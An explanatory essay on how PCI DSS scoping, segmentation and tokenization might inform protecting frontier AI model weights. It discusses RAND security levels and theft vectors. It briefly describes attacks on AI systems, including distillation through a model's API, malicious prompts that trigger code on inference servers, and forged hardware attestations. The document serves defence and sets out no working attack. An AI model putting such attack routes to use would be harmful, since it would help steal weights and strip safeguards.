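# PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation as a Model for Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights

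## Payment card rules and model weights: the background

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the card industry's set of security rules for organizations that handle payment card data. It applies to shops, their banks and payment processors, and the companies that run computers for them. How much of a company the rules cover depends largely on how its network is laid out. The rules cover the people, procedures and computers that handle card data, and anything that could endanger that data. A company that keeps its card data in a small, well-separated part of its network can therefore set its own, lighter rules for everything else.

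Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, have a problem similar to the card industry's. One asset, the model's weights, is worth a great deal to a thief, and it sits inside a large organization whose staff want to work fast. The card industry has been setting boundaries around its own sensitive data since 2004.

### Who wrote the card rules and who must follow them

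Card fraud rose in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and each of the big card companies (the "card brands") responded by creating its own security program. A shop that accepted several brands therefore had to follow several sets of rules. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012), the common standard began as an alignment of Visa's and Mastercard's rules. Version 1.0 came out in December 2004. Two years later, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the Council, which has maintained the standard since.

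Rival companies share a security standard largely because one careless merchant endangers everyone else. A card number stolen from one shop can be used to buy goods in another, and the shop that lost it bears only part of the damage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of US security regimes for the research organization RAND, groups PCI DSS with the rules for the electric grid because in both industries the participants depend on one another, and a consortium stepped in to keep one member's negligence from undermining the whole. A breach at one company can do great damage. In late 2013 thieves took some 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* (2015).

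The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard, but the card brands and banks enforce it through contracts. A merchant can take cards only because a bank, its "acquirer", processes the payments and has agreed to the card brands' terms. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* makes acquirers and card-issuing banks responsible for the compliance of merchants and service providers. If a merchant fails to comply, Visa may charge the bank, which can then penalize the merchant. There are now six brands, UnionPay being the sixth, and the Council refers companies to each brand for the details of its compliance program. The brands and acquirers decide whether a company must comply and whether it must prove that it does. US federal law does not require compliance, though Nevada has written the standard into state law.

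The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is 4.0.1. Its twelve principal requirements range from network controls and encryption to physical access, logging and staff policy. Work on a successor has only begun. The Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) set a comment period of 3 June to 20 July 2026, and its announcement, *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*, invited ideas on how the standard could support "future technology and AI innovation".

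### One card payment in a bookshop

When a customer buys a novel with a payment card, the shop's terminal reads the long number that identifies the account, which the Council calls the primary account number. This number is the defining piece of *cardholder data*. The customer's name, the card's expiration date and a short service code also count as cardholder data when they appear alongside it.

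The terminal also handles *sensitive authentication data*, which covers the full contents of the magnetic stripe or their equivalent on the chip, the PIN, and the card verification code that customers enter for online purchases.

Once the sale is over, different rules apply to the bookshop's two kinds of data. If the shop needs the card number, say for refunds, it may keep it, but it must make the stored number unreadable, for example with strong encryption. It may store the name and expiration date with the number unencrypted, although they still need protection. The PCI Security Standards Council forbids merchants to store sensitive authentication data after the bank has authorized the payment, even in encrypted form, so a burglar who copies the shop's records should find no PINs in them.

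The *cardholder data environment*, or CDE, consists of the system components, people and processes that store, process or transmit cardholder data or sensitive authentication data. In the shop, these are the terminal, the back-office server that stores card numbers, the network equipment between them, the clerk who takes orders by telephone, and the procedure she follows when she writes a card number down.

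The CDE also includes any computer that has unrestricted connectivity to one that handles card numbers, even if it handles none itself. If the bookshop's stock-control PC shares an open network with the back-office server, the PC is in the CDE. The standard's *scope*, meaning everything its requirements apply to, is wider still and includes anything that could affect the security of the data, such as the server that checks staff passwords. On a "flat" network, which has no internal barriers, everything is in scope, including the machine that prints the bookshop's posters.

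### What weights are, and why losing them is worse

Training an AI model repeatedly adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The final values encode what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which gave the field most of its vocabulary, sets out the case for guarding weights. They combine the results of everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the data and the research. A thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but that is a much smaller secret, and the weights may reveal it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word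 or a piece of one). Both models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs matters because a thief with the weights pays only to run the model.

Copies of the weights exist at every stage of a model's life. During training, they sit in the memory of the machines doing the work, and the developer saves snapshots at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of progress. The finished weights go into storage, usually with backups. During inference, when the model answers requests, each group of servers running it needs its own copy in memory. A popular model may run on many such groups across several data centers, some of which belong to other companies. Researchers who test or modify the model make further copies.

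A bank that learns of a stolen card number cancels it and sends the customer a new card, so the thief's copy becomes almost worthless. No one can cancel stolen model weights, and the thief can run them on private hardware, beyond the developer's monitoring and restrictions, and pass them on. According to RAND, a leading model has already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

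Card companies can tolerate some theft because they can limit the damage afterwards. The damage from stolen model weights can't be limited in this way, so a boundary around them has to stop every attempt. This makes the card industry's record less reassuring as a guide to protecting weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to access the weights. RAND included most of them because its researchers found evidence that someone had used them in the real world. It included a few because most of the experts who commented judged them new but likely, or because several experts testified to cases that are not public.

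*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's essay arguing for a national program to secure AI systems, reprints the list of attack vectors under nine headings. Nevo was the RAND report's first author. Much of the list would be familiar to a bank: unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, and tampering by suppliers. It also includes armed break-in and military takeover, which do not concern PCI DSS assessors. Five vectors are specific to AI, including distillation, the training of a second model on the first one's outputs to give it similar abilities. One of the plainest entries, "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", applies fully to both the bookshop and the AI developer.

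RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, by resources and skill, and asked experts to estimate how feasible each attack would be for each category. The scores are rough averages of opinion, not measurements, and RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. RAND used this work to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. Nevo explains that a developer at SL2 can stop professional opportunists but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders. A developer at SL5 might plausibly stop the most capable states.

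Nevo does not say where any company currently stands on this scale. In his essay, which is undated but cites events from 2025, he claims that no existing facility or security plan could meet the top of the scale, which would require making full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state. He writes that if national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the United States would be years away from it.

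Nevo's evidence about particular companies concerns what they had promised. Google DeepMind's published plan was to reach SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI, on his reading, had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These are a critic's readings of documents that companies revise, and a company's defenses can be better or worse than its commitments. Nevo is also arguing for a program that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Still, if he is even roughly right, the gap between developers' promises and SL5 was large, and it is hard to imagine a company closing it everywhere at once.

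### The case for a small, heavily guarded environment

The practical question is whether a developer can confine the heaviest controls to a small environment around the weights and leave the rest of the company free to work quickly. The card industry has long experience with this approach. No published standard appears to apply PCI DSS scoping to model weights. The nearest design is the Weight Enclave, the most restricted zone in the SL5 Standard (2026). Applying the card industry's experience to weights therefore rests on analogy, and the analogy applies more to the scoping method than to the specific controls. The PCI Security Standards Council describes PCI DSS as a minimum set of requirements for protecting account data, and a control that adequately protects a bookshop's card data may do nothing to slow an intelligence service trying to steal weights.

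The Council does not require companies to separate card data from the rest of their networks, but it strongly recommends doing so because separation can reduce the cost of assessments and controls, and can lower risk by gathering the data into fewer, better-controlled places. For an AI developer, speed probably matters more than the audit bill. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies racing one another may see security as a costly constraint on development and cut corners, and a control that gets in every researcher's way is an obvious candidate. A strict rule is much easier to defend when it burdens only a small team. Separation also reduces the amount of code to secure. Nevo notes that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines. Nobody can harden all of that, but hardening a small part is at least conceivable. Weights are also well suited to confinement. According to RAND, most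 uses of them do not require free access to read the full set, so staff can work through interfaces that resist copying. Frontier weights also take up terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice than that of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

The main doubt is that too much traffic needs to cross the boundary. The bookshop sends a few digits per sale to a known bank, while an AI developer makes money by letting strangers send text to the machines that hold the weights and returning the answers. RAND concedes that this need for constant online availability puts "challenging constraints" on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model. Distillation uses those same answers, and an attacker can send a prompt that triggers unintended code on the server through the same channel customers use. Employees, AI agents that write and run code, and the hosting companies that own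 the hardware also have legitimate business near the weights. PCI DSS sets a demanding test for excluding any system. It is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of the protected data even with an attacker in control of it. A server that compiles the inference software may never hold the weights, but whoever controls it can change the code that runs next to them, and a large developer has many such servers.

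## Deciding which systems are in scope under PCI DSS

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) has a company start by assuming that every system it runs is in scope, then remove a system only after verifying that it belongs outside. This makes sense because including a harmless system creates some unnecessary work, while leaving out a dangerous one can give an attacker a poorly guarded way in that the company may discover only after a breach.

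Companies may use a method other than the one in the guidance. The Council wrote the guidance for version 3.2 of the standard, so its requirement numbers are out of date, but version 4.0.1 still refers readers to it. The company decides which systems are in scope and records its reasoning, which an assessor then checks.

### Following the card number

The exercise starts with a list of every way card data enters the company. Suppose the bookshop has grown into a chain with a head office, a warehouse and a website, and now takes cards at the tills, over the telephone and online. The company follows the data from each channel until someone destroys it or passes it on. PCI DSS version 4.0.1 also requires companies to cover the later stages of a payment, including refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute). The refund desk may look up a card number months after the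 sale, on a computer that wasn't used for the sale.

Customers sometimes send card data that the company didn't ask for, such as a card number in an email. The company can then either treat email as part of the CDE and secure it accordingly, or securely delete the message and take steps to stop customers from sending card data that way again. In *Assessor Viewpoint* (Goodspeed, 2016), an interview conducted for the Council, assessor Jacob Ansari also recommends asking whether rarely used payment channels are worth the cost of compliance. Closing a channel is probably the cheapest way to reduce scope.

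Next, the company maps how the data moves and records every person, process and machine that handles it. These form the core of the CDE. The map has to include backups and places where nobody meant to put card data. For example, a program that crashes while handling a payment may write the card number to an error log or leave it in a memory dump, a saved copy of the computer's memory. The Council suggests using a data discovery tool to search for card numbers across the company's systems, including those outside the presumed CDE.

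A clerk who takes telephone orders is part of the cardholder data environment (CDE), but the company doesn't have to separate her from her colleagues. The controls on systems and procedures should already ensure that only authorized staff can access the data.

The company then looks for everything else that can interact with or influence the CDE, which often expands the scope well beyond the card systems. For example, the chain's website might send customers to another company's payment page and never receive a card number. The server that redirects them is still in scope because an attacker who controls it could send them to a fake payment page.

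### The three categories

The PCI Security Standards Council sorts systems into three categories, which a company considers in order. A system that meets any criterion for a higher category belongs there, even if it also fits a lower one.

The first category, *CDE systems*, includes every system that handles card data or sensitive authentication data, and every system on the same network segment as one that does. A segment is a part of a network whose machines can normally reach one another directly. Version 4.0.1 instead refers to "unrestricted connectivity", which fits cloud networks better because software there can separate two machines on the same segment or give machines on different segments free access to each other.

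*Connected-to and security-impacting systems* come next. A system belongs in this category if any of the following is true:

- It can reach the CDE from another network segment.
- It can reach the CDE through another system.
- It can affect the CDE's configuration or security, or how the company handles card data.
- It provides a security service to the CDE, such as checking passwords or distributing patches (software repairs).
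- It supports a PCI DSS requirement, for example by storing security logs or keeping their clocks accurate.
- It separates the CDE from out-of-scope systems, as a firewall does.

Even a narrow connection puts a system in this category. A server that can send only one kind of message to one machine in the CDE is still in scope, so that someone checks the controls on that connection. Which PCI DSS requirements apply to an in-scope system depends on its function and location, and some may not apply. Ansari warns that companies need careful analysis to justify leaving a requirement out.

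Only then does the company consider whether a system is *out of scope*. To qualify, the system must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not store, process or transmit card data or sensitive authentication data.
- It is not on the same network segment as a system that does.
- It cannot connect to any system in the CDE.
- It cannot use an in-scope system to reach the CDE or affect one of its security controls.
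- It meets none of the criteria for a connected-to or security-impacting system.

The ban on using an in-scope system as a stepping stone addresses what Ansari calls the "connected to connected to" problem. Suppose a head-office laptop can contact the patch server, which can contact the card database. The laptop is in scope if someone using it could take over the patch server, or otherwise use that server to reach the database or weaken its protection. The chain of connections alone doesn't bring the laptop into scope.

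The laptop can even share a network segment with the patch server and stay out of scope, as long as controls stop it from exploiting the server. These might include a firewall on the server, a short list of people who may log in, and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. The company must verify the controls before it excludes the laptop, and at least once a year afterwards.

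### Assuming the attacker is already an administrator

A system is out of scope only if it could not affect the CDE even when an attacker has administrator rights on it. This test is much stricter than asking whether the system normally connects to the CDE. A marketing employee's laptop may have no database software, and the employee may have no password for the card server, but an attacker with administrator rights can install software, turn off the laptop's firewall and record any password typed on it. The company therefore has to rely on safeguards that the laptop doesn't control, such as a separate firewall or protections on the machine the attacker is trying to reach.

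The Council's criterion for an out-of-scope system is that it "could not" affect the CDE, but in practice the Council asks only for "reasonable assurance" that an attacker can't use the system to compromise one that is in scope. No company can prove that its firewall has no undiscovered flaws. Reasonable assurance may be enough against ordinary card thieves, but it is worth much less against the most capable states in RAND's classification, which may know about flaws that the defender doesn't. An AI developer that adopted the criterion would therefore also have to specify which attackers it was defending against.

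### Which barriers reduce scope

After identifying the systems in scope, the company limits connections between the CDE and other in-scope systems to those the business needs. It then segments the CDE from everything that doesn't need to interact with it.

On a flat network, every system is in scope, even if its users have no interest in card numbers. If a till in one shop shares an unsegmented network with the warehouse computers, an attacker who takes over any of those computers can try to connect to the till.

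Dividing a network into segments doesn't by itself take any of them out of scope, because routers can pass traffic between them. The PCI Security Standards Council requires controls built specifically to enforce the separation and to stop an attack on an out-of-scope network from reaching card data. It also warns that virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware) may have a hidden connection through the hardware or the software that manages them. Someone who understands the technology has to judge whether an attacker could exploit that connection.

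A firewall can take a system out of scope only if it prevents access to the CDE. Rules that only restrict access make a connection safer but leave the connected system in scope. Suppose the chain's firewall allows three head-office computers to connect to the card database and refuses all other head-office traffic. This restriction helps meet a PCI DSS requirement, but the three computers remain in scope because an attacker who takes over one of them can use its connection to the database. If the firewall also blocks every connection between the CDE and the warehouse network, that rule can count as segmentation and take the warehouse out of scope, provided there is no other route to the CDE.

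Companies often object that they can't block so much, and Ansari has heard clients call segmentation unrealistic "time and again". He points out that other departments need the shops' sales and inventory data, which can be harder to use if the shops are cut off. But he answers that clients shouldn't confuse a risk assessment with an "inconvenience assessment". The objection has some force, because people will look for ways around a boundary that stops necessary work. But the chain's head office doesn't need a path to customers' card numbers to find out how many novels it sold.

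### Sharing a login server

The Council's first worked example covers *shared services*, which are systems that support both the CDE and the rest of the company. They include servers that check passwords, distribute patches, make backups and synchronize clocks. They are in scope because they serve the CDE. The difficulty is letting office computers use them without bringing the whole office into scope.

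The solution is to divide the network into three zones: the corporate network, shared services and the CDE. The company then sets up the following rules:

- Firewalls block all connection attempts between the corporate network and the CDE.
- The CDE exchanges traffic only with designated shared-services systems, for documented business needs, apart from secured connections to the bank or payment processor.
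- Office computers can use shared services only for specific purposes. A workstation may send login requests to the password server, for example, but nothing else.
- Administrators can manage shared services only from inside that zone. They can manage the CDE only from inside the CDE or from designated shared-services machines, and the latter route requires multi-factor authentication.
- The accounts that office staff use for shared services have no access to the CDE.

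If an attacker gains administrator rights on a marketing laptop in this company, the firewall still stops the laptop from contacting the card database. The attacker can send login requests to the password server, but can't open an administrator's session on it from the corporate network. Stealing the marketing employee's password doesn't help either, since her account doesn't work in the CDE.

The attacker's one remaining route is to exploit a flaw in the password server through the login requests it has to accept. If that worked, the attacker would control a machine that the CDE relies on, so the full PCI DSS controls apply to the shared-services zone, and the company monitors traffic between that zone and the CDE. The corporate network is out of scope only once the company has tested the barriers and confirmed that they work.

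### The administrator's workstation

In the Council's second example, an administrator manages systems in all three zones from a workstation on the corporate network. The company has to give the administrator access to the CDE while keeping the other computers on that network out of scope.

The Council treats the arrangement as if the administrator were working from home, with the corporate network as untrusted as a home network. All access goes through a *jump box*, a computer in the shared-services zone that the company has specially configured to withstand attacks. To repair a card server, the administrator goes through several steps:

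1. She logs in to a workstation that only designated administrators may use and that has its own firewall.
2. She connects to the jump box using multi-factor authentication. At least one proof of identity must be independent of the workstation and physically in her possession, such as a smart card.
3. The account she uses there gives her no special privileges on the jump box itself.
4. She uses a different account to administer the CDE from the jump box.

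Firewalls prevent the workstation from connecting to the CDE directly and stop other corporate computers from connecting to the jump box. Monitoring and data-loss prevention tools detect and block transfers of card data from the CDE to the jump box. Administrators can manage the jump box only from its own console, so an attacker can't reconfigure it over the network.

A workstation that can affect the security of the cardholder data environment (CDE) is fully in scope, even if it never stores or processes card data. Its neighbors can stay out of scope if the segmentation controls pass their tests, so identical computers on the same office network can fall under very different rules.

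The Council admits that neither example deals with an attacker who takes over an administrator's account on an out-of-scope network and uses it to enter the CDE. This gap is significant because stealing an account can be easier than breaking through a firewall, and a company that copied only the network diagram would miss it. The Council recommends limiting each account to the systems or network segments where its owner has an assigned role.

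### Applying the controls and keeping the map current

With the boundary in place, the company works out which PCI DSS requirements apply to each in-scope system, process and person, and implements them. It must then keep the controls working and update the scope whenever something changes.

The current standard makes much of this mandatory. The PCI Security Standards Council requires an up-to-date inventory of in-scope components that describes what each one does. The company must confirm its scope at least once a year and after any significant change to the in-scope environment. Each time, it must identify its data flows, storage locations, in-scope systems, segmentation controls and outside connections, and justify excluding each environment it considers out of scope. The assessor's own check of the scope does not replace this work.

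Service providers, such as firms that process payments for many shops, must confirm their scope every six months. They tend to hold more card data, and their networks are larger and change more often, so they are more likely to overlook something. They must also review the scope after a major reorganization, such as a merger, and report the results to senior management. A frontier AI developer's network is also large and constantly changing, so the developer resembles a service provider more than a bookshop. Even six months seems long for a company that starts new computing clusters every few weeks.

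### Cloud services and zero trust

The diagrams in the 2017 guidance show zones separated by firewalls, but many companies now rent computers from several cloud providers and create or delete them in minutes. An industry group with contributors from more than 81 companies helped produce the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) to address these networks. The group's chair, Kandyce Young, told Malone (2024), in *Coffee with the Council Podcast*, that the document builds on the earlier guidance and does not update it. The test for excluding a system from scope is the same, but it is harder to apply in these networks.

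Some connections may be hard to find because they exist only briefly. In a "serverless" service, the cloud provider sets up a computing environment when the customer's code needs to run. If the settings allow the code to connect to a system in the CDE, the PCI Security Standards Council counts it as connected-to, even though the connection exists only while the code runs. A network scan at any other time would miss the connection, so the company has to examine the settings as well.

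Companies define cloud networks in code, so a programmer making a simple change may remove a barrier without noticing, and the next automated update will put the mistake into effect. The scope therefore includes the automated systems that build, test and install software in the CDE, the code repositories they use, and their accounts, which often have extensive privileges. The company also has to consider the cloud provider's hardware and management software. A private link between two clouds does not count as segmentation by itself, because it may connect large groups of systems that include out-of-scope machines.

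Under *zero trust*, no user or device gets access merely because it is on the company's network. Software checks each request against rules about who is asking, from which device and for what. The scope boundary can then surround a single machine, or even one process on it, rather than the whole network segment that a traditional scope would include.

Such fine boundaries can make the scope smaller, but they give the company more rules to get right. The Council warns that attackers may find it easier to get in while a company is moving to zero trust, so the company may need extra barriers during the move. It also notes that many popular products leave some security features off by default. Istio, a tool that controls traffic between programs, accepts unencrypted connections unless an administrator sets a stricter mode. Whoever controls the central system that distributes the rules may be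 able to change every boundary at once, which makes that system an obvious target.

The 2024 guidance also describes how a company can take systems out of scope by placing a *proxy*, an intermediary that receives requests and passes on the permitted ones, between them and the CDE. The proxy remains in scope. It must end each incoming connection and start a new one to the CDE, and the traffic from the systems behind it must not carry card data. Those systems can then be out of scope if they can't access the CDE or affect its security, even indirectly.

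This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 guidance, under which a system that can reach the CDE through another system is in scope. The best explanation is probably that a jump box gives its user a working session inside the CDE, while a well-designed proxy accepts only limited requests and returns limited answers. But a malicious request can still do harm when the proxy forwards it over a new connection. If the request exploits a flaw in the card server, the excluded system has affected the CDE. The exclusion therefore depends on how well the proxy limits what it forwards.

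### Where companies go wrong

Some companies draw the boundary in the wrong place because they have forgotten where their card data is. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, its technology chief, Troy Leach, says that breach investigators keep finding victims who didn't know the compromised systems contained card data. A discovery tool may find card numbers in an old log or backup, but if nobody runs one, a thief may find them first. Once the company learns of the data, it has to delete or protect it, and work out how it got there so that the same process doesn't put it back.

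Companies also overlook systems that support the CDE without handling card data. Ansari says that many organizations did not consider administrators' workstations or IT management systems in scope until the Council published its guidance. Warning signs include a network diagram that shows the tills and the card database but not the server that checks their passwords, and an office account that also works inside the CDE. Leach attributes many breaches to indirect connections that companies overlooked while "trying to do the right thing". His account shows that the Council is familiar with the problem, but he gives no figures on how common it is.

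Even when a company classifies its systems correctly, an attacker may start by breaking into an out-of-scope machine. Such machines are attractive targets because they often have fewer controls and less monitoring. From there, the attacker looks for a route into an in-scope system and then into the CDE. If a machine on a supposedly isolated network can get a response from a card server, the segmentation has failed. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, many victims learned only after a breach that the segmentation they relied on wasn't working.

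The Council therefore strongly recommends basic security for out-of-scope systems too, including patches, strong logins and limited access to public networks. Adding these protections does not bring a system into scope. A company that neglects them because an assessor won't check relies entirely on the boundary, and may not notice an attacker who spends months on the unmonitored side looking for a way through.

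## Replacing sensitive data with something worthless to thieves

Segmentation keeps other systems away from card data. A company can shrink its scope further by replacing the data in most of its systems with *tokens*, substitute values that a thief can't use. The bookshop chain's refund desk can then work without card numbers. An AI developer could copy this approach only if its staff and customers had something they could use in place of the weights.

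### How a token replaces a card number

In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), a typical exchange has four steps. Suppose a till has just read a customer's card:

1. The payment program sends the card number to the tokenization system, along with proof of the program's identity.
2. The tokenization system checks the proof. If the check fails, it refuses the request and logs the attempt.
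3. The system creates a token, or finds the one it already has for that card, and records the token and card number together in a database called the *card data vault*.
4. The system sends back the token, which is all that the chain's other systems store.

An approved program can exchange a token for the original card number. The Council advises merchants to choose a system that never gives card numbers back, because a merchant that can retrieve them keeps its own environment in scope.

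Random tokens are probably the safest, since they have no mathematical relationship to the card number. Some systems instead compute the token from the card number using a one-way function, which nobody can directly reverse. But a thief may still be able to recover the number if the company also keeps a shortened version showing its first six and last four digits. Only six digits of a 16-digit number are then missing, so one who can run the same function has at most a million candidates to try.

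The vault, the token service and their encryption keys are always part of the CDE. Any program that can exchange card numbers for tokens, or the reverse, is in scope, and so is anything connected to the tokenization system. The till that first reads the card stays in scope too. A server that handles only tokens can leave scope if the company segments it from all of these systems and an attacker who controlled it couldn't obtain a card number. If the server used to store card numbers, the company first has to find and delete the old copies.

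Tokenization concentrates the risk in the vault, which the Council says is often the most attractive target. The Council suggests that the vault may need stronger controls than PCI DSS requires. Stronger controls are practical there because the vault is small.

A token is worth using only if it is useless to a thief and still serves most of the company's later needs. The chain can use tokens to issue refunds, handle disputed payments and recognize returning customers in its loyalty scheme. Some tokens can also start a new payment, and these "high-value tokens" may be as valuable to a thief as the card number, even if nobody can recover the number from them. The Council warns that they might therefore remain in scope.

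### Encryption and the location of the key

*Point-to-point encryption* (P2PE) protects the card number before it reaches the tokenization system. The terminal encrypts the number as it reads the card, and the payment provider decrypts it. Merchants that qualify for the short form in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ P2PE* (2024) have no access to readable account data on any computer system. If the bookshop combines P2PE with tokenization, the only card numbers on its equipment are inside the terminal. Far fewer requirements then apply, but the Council still expects the shop to protect the terminal and any paper records.

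Encrypting card data doesn't by itself take it out of scope, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026). If the chain encrypts its card database and stores the key on the same server, an attacker who takes over the server gets both. Encrypted data also stays in scope if the key is elsewhere in the same environment, or if the company holding the data can access the key.

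The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service* (2026) says, however, that an outside company holding encrypted data for someone else may be able to treat it as out of scope if the company has access to neither the keys nor the readable data. For example, a firm that stores the chain's encrypted backups under these conditions remains responsible for controlling access to the storage, but it doesn't have to treat the backups as card data.

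An AI developer could apply this rule almost unchanged to model weights. A storage company could hold encrypted backups of a model while the developer kept the key elsewhere. The main difference is that the developer has no equivalent of issuing new cards if the key leaks later, so a thief might keep the encrypted file for years in the hope of stealing the key.

### Why a bank can cancel a card number

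A bank can cancel a stolen card number because the number only refers to an account on the bank's computers. Tokenization depends on the same fact, since one reference can replace another as long as someone keeps the table that connects them.

The Council even allows companies to exclude a card number from scope, for example one in old test data, after they verify that it can't be used to make payments and doesn't pose a fraud risk. The card's expiration isn't enough proof, because banks often reuse the number with a new expiration date.

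Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of the weights, because weights don't refer to anything the developer controls. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a policy submission about models with published weights, points out that users can remove the safety guardrails from such models with minimal effort. A thief could do the same to a stolen model. A stolen copy loses value as newer models overtake it, but this may happen too slowly to help the developer.

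### What could serve as a token for weights

The closest counterpart is access through an interface. A user sends text to the model along with an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the account, and receives an answer. The key contains no information about the weights, and the developer can cancel it in seconds. Interface access meets most business needs, including serving customers and testing the model's behavior. It is less suitable for researchers who have to inspect or change the weights, although the developer could run some of their experiments for them.

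A stolen API key is still valuable, however, because until the developer cancels it, the thief can use the model at someone else's expense and may collect answers for distillation. It therefore resembles a high-value token. By the card industry's reasoning, the systems that issue and check such keys should be protected even though they never touch the weights.

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who lacks the decryption key, but staff can do little with them except store and move them. Encryption can still take many backup systems out of the weight environment, the developer's counterpart of the CDE.

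Another option is to split the weights across machines. Developers already do this with large models, whose weights don't fit on one accelerator (a chip designed for AI calculations). But each accelerator holds real weights, so a thief who reads its memory gets a usable piece of the model. The accelerators also exchange data constantly, so they would be in the same environment under PCI DSS reasoning.

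Cryptographers have a stronger way to split a secret. To store a weight *w*, the developer picks a random number *r* and puts *r* on one machine and *w* − *r* on another. If the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, each stored number looks random and reveals nothing about *w* on its own, but adding the two recovers it. This works well for backups. A model can also run on the separate parts without combining them, but the machines have to exchange so many messages that this is far too slow for serving a frontier model.

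The developer could also give staff a smaller model for routine work. Its theft would usually do less damage, but unlike a token, it would still be worth something to a thief because its weights are usable. Staff would still need the frontier model for the hardest tasks. If the developer trained the smaller model on the larger one's answers, a thief might also get more of the larger model's abilities than the smaller model's size suggests.

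*Reclaiming “Open AI”* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes something closer to a true token. People could download a model and run it on their own machines, but it would work properly only with the owner's authorization. If the authorization check withstood tampering, a stolen copy would be nearly worthless. But the position paper is mainly about giving model owners control and income while keeping access open, which is a different problem from stopping spies. A thief with a private copy would have unlimited time to remove the check, so a developer would need strong evidence before treating the copy as harmless.

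All of these options still require usable weights somewhere. To produce an answer, a model turns the input into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a table of weights, then repeats this kind of calculation many times with different tables. The results depend on the actual values of the weights. *Homomorphic encryption*, a way of doing arithmetic on encrypted numbers, could in principle keep those values hidden throughout, but it is far too slow for frontier models.

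The bookshop needs a card number only briefly during a sale and can use a token afterwards, but an AI model uses its weights to generate every word. Interfaces and encryption can take offices and backup stores out of the weight environment, but the training clusters, the inference servers and the system that releases the decryption keys have to stay in it. These are among the developer's busiest machines, so they are much harder to isolate than a card vault.

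### Running a model inside protected hardware

*Confidential computing* is an attempt to shrink the exposed core to the inside of the hardware. A processor sets up a protected area whose contents other software on the machine can't read, even if an administrator runs it. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
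2. An inference server starts its software in the protected area.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret built into the chip. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read, and the server decrypts the weights there.

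This protects the weights from someone who copies the server's disk and from a hosting company's administrator who tries to read its memory. It can also stop an employee from running a modified inference program that saves the weights to a file, because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

However, an attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws. If a malicious prompt exploits a bug in the approved program, the attacker could read the decrypted weights from inside the protected area. Anyone who can add software to the approved list can obtain the decryption key. By PCI DSS logic, the key service, the approved list and the systems that build the software are all in scope.

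The hosting company's position is less clear. It can't straightforwardly use the storage company's exemption, because the encrypted weights and their key are on the same server. It could argue that it has no access to the key, but the strength of that argument depends on how well the hardware keeps the key from the company.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI accelerators with its H100 chip, and its Blackwell generation added protection for the links between accelerators. In January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a whole rack of processors and accelerators. This matters for frontier models because they run on many chips at once. These are Nvidia's own claims, and they don't establish that the hardware would withstand an attack by a capable state.

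Attackers who can physically reach the machine are a reason for caution. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recovered signing keys from protected Intel systems, and used them to forge attestations. They also showed that this could undermine set-ups with Nvidia's confidential accelerators, which rely on the main processor's attestation too. Intel and AMD treat this kind of physical attack as outside what their products are meant to stop, but a developer guarding weights in someone else's building can't ignore it as easily.

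Products built on this hardware inherit its weaknesses. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, offers a Weight Custody Manifest, but a developer should not rely on the company's claims about it until independent testers confirm them. A record of who holds the weights would be of little use if an attacker could forge the attestation it depends on.

### How attackers moved to the payment page

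Online shops have long tried to reduce scope by handing the payment form to a specialist provider. The card number then never passes through the shop's servers, but customers still type it into a browser, often on a page that the shop controls, and attackers have turned to stealing it there.

Web pages contain *scripts*, small programs that run in the customer's browser. The bookshop might use them for menus, advertising or counting visitors. A script from one company can also load others from companies the shop has never heard of. *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2025) links the growth of script attacks to this reliance on outside code. An attacker who alters a script on an unprotected payment page may be able to copy the card number as the customer types it.

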